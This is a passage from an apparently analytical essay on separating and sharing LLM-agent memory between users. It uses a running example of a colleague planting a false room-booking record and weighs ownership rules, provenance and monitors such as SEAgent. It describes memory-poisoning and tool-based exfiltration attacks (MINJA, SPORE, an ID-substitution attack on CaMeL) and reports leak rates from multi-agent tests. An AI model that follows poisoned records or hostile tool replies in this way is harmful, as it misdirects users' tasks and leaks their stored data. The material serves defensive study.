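An ownership rule also has to apply to copies of information that the system has stored in another form. *MemLeak* (2026) studies a related problem, in which someone asks an agent to forget a fact but the agent can still recover it from an image it has kept. Its main measure is the share of facts that leak from one form of storage after being removed from another. This measures forgetting rather than separation between users, but an operator who deletes Mara's record faces the same problem if the agent has already written its contents into a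 summary.

### Sharing some records and not others

Several designs let selected records cross between users. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, has a private tier and a shared tier. According to *AIM*, it represents permissions as a bipartite graph, with users on one side, agents on the other, and a line wherever a user may use an agent. The permissions can change over time, and each record carries a fixed account of its origin.

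Suppose Mara and Tom both have access to the booking agent, but only Mara has access to the finance agent. A system could then offer Tom shared records from the booking agent and withhold those from the finance agent. If the company later removed Mara's access to the finance agent, the system would need the records' provenance, as well as her new permissions, to identify the ones she should no longer receive.

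Keeping this kind of provenance is practical. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four records, with each record after the first derived from the one before. They could trace every chain back to its start and identify the correct writer at each step. An administrator who found a bad record could use such a chain to find any records that agents had derived from it.

AIM uses a language model to label each new memory public or private, and shares the public ones. The labels were correct in 96 per cent of cases on the researchers' own benchmark of 672 interactions. Only the person who created a record may change or delete it, even if it is public, so Mara can't overwrite Tom's note that Cedar is open, but she can add her own. AIM instructs the model to treat information about shared resources as public, and a meeting room is a shared resource. A false claim that Birch has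 replaced Cedar would therefore probably go to everyone, even with the labelling working as intended.

Privacy rules leave this gap because they ask who would be harmed by seeing a record. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, state the usual conditions clearly. They propose a memory system called MIXUA, which turns past tasks into short lessons and decides who may read each one. For a lesson e, let G(e) be the set of users and agents for whom it is valid, and D(e) the set that can see it without exposing private information about the person it came from. The audience must satisfy

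Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

A preference for short replies might be harmless to disclose but valid for only one person. Everyone might benefit from a password reset procedure that contains a detail only one person should see. Mara's lesson about Cedar contains nothing private, so D(e) includes the whole company. The lesson is valid for nobody, so G(e) should be empty, but a system that checks validity using her session cannot detect this.

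Lum and Zhang's system treats any record with a missing or damaged sharing policy as private. In 450 trials with everything set to private, it never showed one agent's record to another. They acknowledge the same limit, which is that this guarantee covers who can see a record but not whether the record is sound.

Lin and colleagues therefore list permission to write to memory and limiting retrieval to the right person as separate requirements. Their other requirements are visible provenance, the ability to restore an earlier state of the memory, and proof that deleted information is gone. In an office, write permissions could let anyone add a tip about using the projector, but let only the facilities team record that a room has closed. Mara could still put her false claim in her own store, but not in the one that Tom's agent reads.

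### Records that can inform but not redirect

A company could also let agents read colleagues' records but restrict which actions those records can influence. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a monitor that runs outside the language model and has most of the features this would need. During each task, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Administrators label each database as trusted or unfiltered, and label each tool by what it does and how sensitive the action is. A policy specifies a path through the graph and whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

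SEAgent keeps each user's history and graph separate and relies on this isolation to deal with malicious users. Its policies cover other attack routes, such as hostile tool output and poisoned databases. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, but the attacks they list use those routes, so the result doesn't measure the isolation between users.

SEAgent's memory for each user stores past requests and tool results unaltered, each tagged with its origin. A language model may select entries but not rewrite them, and when an old entry returns to the prompt, the graph shows where it came from. This prevents a problem with summaries seen in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, where doubtful claims came to look like facts when models consolidated histories.

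If the booking company kept its common bank, it could label the bank unfiltered and block any booking made after the agent had read from it. This rule, which resembles the low-water-mark version of the Biba model, would stop Mara but also block nearly every other booking. A narrower rule would let the agent read colleagues' records but prevent those records from changing where it looks up a booking.

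Suppose Tom asks for Cedar on Thursday at ten. Before the agent opens the memory bank, the system fixes the room as Cedar, based on his request. The agent then retrieves three records. One explains that bookings for Cedar need a project code, one is an ordinary booking, and one is Mara's. The agent follows Mara's record and tries to look up Birch in the calendar. The system rejects the call because the room doesn't match the one in Tom's request. The agent then looks up Cedar, finds it free and books it, using the project code it learned from the first record. If the calendar shows that Cedar is closed, the agent may suggest Birch, but Tom has to agree.

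The rule has to cover the name of the room as well as the order of the steps. Ji and colleagues show why with an attack on CaMeL, a design that plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. A homeowner asks the agent to let his daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker's text in that message supplies a different ID, so the agent carries out exactly the steps it planned but lets the wrong person in. Mara's record works similarly, since the agent is right to look up a room and book it, but the record leads it to the wrong room.

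SEAgent's policies can compare a tool's arguments with a fixed pattern, but the room changes with every request, so this rule would need an extension. It would also need a definite value to protect. For the health-records agent, the system could require that any patient number in the agent's code also appear in the clinician's question, which would have blocked the substitution in Dong and colleagues' published example. In the shopping attack, the user describes a kind of product and the agent chooses the item, so no single value can be fixed in advance. The same problem arises if Tom asks for "the usual room" or "somewhere quiet". The system could then consult his own past bookings but not his colleagues'.

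The rule has drawbacks and gaps even where it applies. If only a colleague's record mentions that Cedar has flooded, the agent will book the flooded room unless it passes the warning on to Tom. If Tom only asks whether Cedar suits a client meeting, there is no lookup to protect, so Mara's record can still influence the answer. The rule is an illustration, and nobody has measured its effect on MINJA's success rate.

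### Leaving the decision to the model

Someone has to define all these rules in advance. A company might prefer to tell the model who works where and let it judge what each person should receive. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as assigning jobs or discharging a hospital patient. Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which users may have it. Scheduling a meeting, for example, might require knowing that a colleague is away between ten and eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

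In the main tests, each user had their own agent, and the agents exchanged messages to complete a task for one of the users. The agents' instructions strongly emphasized privacy. The table gives the percentage of restricted facts that reached a user who should not have had them, both when messages went through a coordinator and when agents communicated directly. The last column gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed correctly when they communicated directly.

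| Model | Facts exposed, through a coordinator | Facts exposed, direct messages | Tasks correct, direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.0 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.9 | 17.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.2 | 16.0 | 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.0 | 10.2 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 13.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.6 | 13.1 | 41.9 |

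Even in the best results, about one restricted fact in ten is exposed, and the newest models are not clearly better than the rest. These rates overstate the exposure in a single run, because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as exposed if it got out in any run. The labels for who may see a fact are also open to some dispute, since human reviewers agreed with them in 80.6 per cent of cases.

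Shared memory increased leaks between users. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, each agent had a private store and a common one that every agent could read and write. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28 per cent to 36–50 per cent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents sent fewer messages because they could read what they needed in memory, so leaks shifted from messages to memory.

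When a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had access to everything, it passed on only 0.2 per cent of personal facts unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a useful fact, and 42.9 per cent of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision.

Gupta and colleagues tested accidental leaks among cooperative users, so these figures measure confidentiality, not resistance to someone like Mara. They are still discouraging for her victims, because the model was good at leaving out information unrelated to the task but poor at leaving out information that seemed relevant. A record about booking Cedar seems highly relevant to a request for Cedar, so a company that relied on the model to leave it out would depend on the kind of judgement the model was worst at.

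### Hijacked accounts and hostile tools

Dong and colleagues argue that their attack could still work if each user's memory were private, because an attacker could hijack an account. They consider this far more feasible than gaining the system-level access that earlier attacks required.

The comparison may be right, but it involves a different attack. MINJA needs only ordinary queries, while an attacker who has taken over Tom's account has Tom's privileges and can book Birch in his name or cancel his meetings without poisoning anything. The reported success rates also do not apply, because they depend on the attacker's records already being in the store that the victim's agent searches. With private banks, the attacker must first break into each victim's store, whereas one set of records in a common bank can affect everyone who asks for Cedar.

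The objection does raise a problem for recovery. If Mara got into Tom's account for an hour and planted records there, the records would remain after he changed his password. A company that restores a hijacked account should therefore close the intruder's session and also check or roll back the agent's memory.

An attacker can get around isolation without stealing a password. Gao, Chen and colleagues describe an attack called SPORE, in which the attacker develops a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather service. The tool's replies cause the agent to search the victim's memory and send the results back to the tool. The agent reads only the victim's own store, so the ownership filter does not block the search. On agents running on GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80 per cent of the stored records when the tool could act without limit, and 47 per cent when the victim's requests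 triggered it only 20 times.

SPORE steals records instead of changing another user's results, but it depends on hostile text that stays in the agent's memory and keeps influencing what the agent does. Private memory banks don't prevent this, just as they didn't prevent the attacks that reached personal assistants through emails and shared documents.

### What isolation costs

Wang and colleagues come close to measuring what a company loses by separating its users' records. They paired five simulated users with seven agents, built from Claude and GPT models, and had them attempt programming, spreadsheet and similar tasks over three rounds. After each round, the system wrote lessons into memory. They repeated each test three times with different arrangements of that memory.

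| Memory | Tasks passed in the last round | Gain over no memory, in points | Gain on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | – | – |
| One store per user | 80.4% | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| One common store | 85.5% | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| MIXUA, with four levels of sharing | 88.1% | 15.3 | 13.0 |

The gains in the last two columns are for the second and third rounds. MIXUA has four levels of sharing: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, and everyone.

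Separate stores, which held only a user's own experience, kept about three quarters of the common store's benefit. They scored 2.7 points lower than the common store overall, and 5.6 points lower on tasks that only other people had tried before, for which a private store could contain no direct experience. They scored 6.5 points lower than MIXUA overall.

More text in the prompt doesn't fully explain MIXUA's advantage. When Wang and colleagues limited each level to 10,000 characters, a version of MIXUA that also reviewed its store after each round used a little over half as much memory per task as the common store, and still gained 13.1 points. Dividing the memory also helped the agents remember what each user wanted. MIXUA retained 90 per cent of users' stated preferences, compared with 37 per cent for the private stores and 11 per cent for the common store.

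These numbers probably overstate the benefit of sharing. The schedule deliberately gave the same tasks to different users, so a lesson from one was often exactly what another needed. Users would lose less from isolation in an office where people do different work, but they might lose as much or more in a hospital where many clinicians query the same database.

The tests also had no attacker. To protect privacy, MIXUA splits each task's history into a reusable part and a protected part and gives them to separate writers, so the writer of shared lessons never receives the protected material. In the tests, at most 0.02 per cent of probes found a planted private fact where other users could read it. But a lesson that Birch has replaced Cedar is not private and looks reusable, so it would pass into the part of the memory that everyone reads. Most of the gain from sharing also comes from that part.
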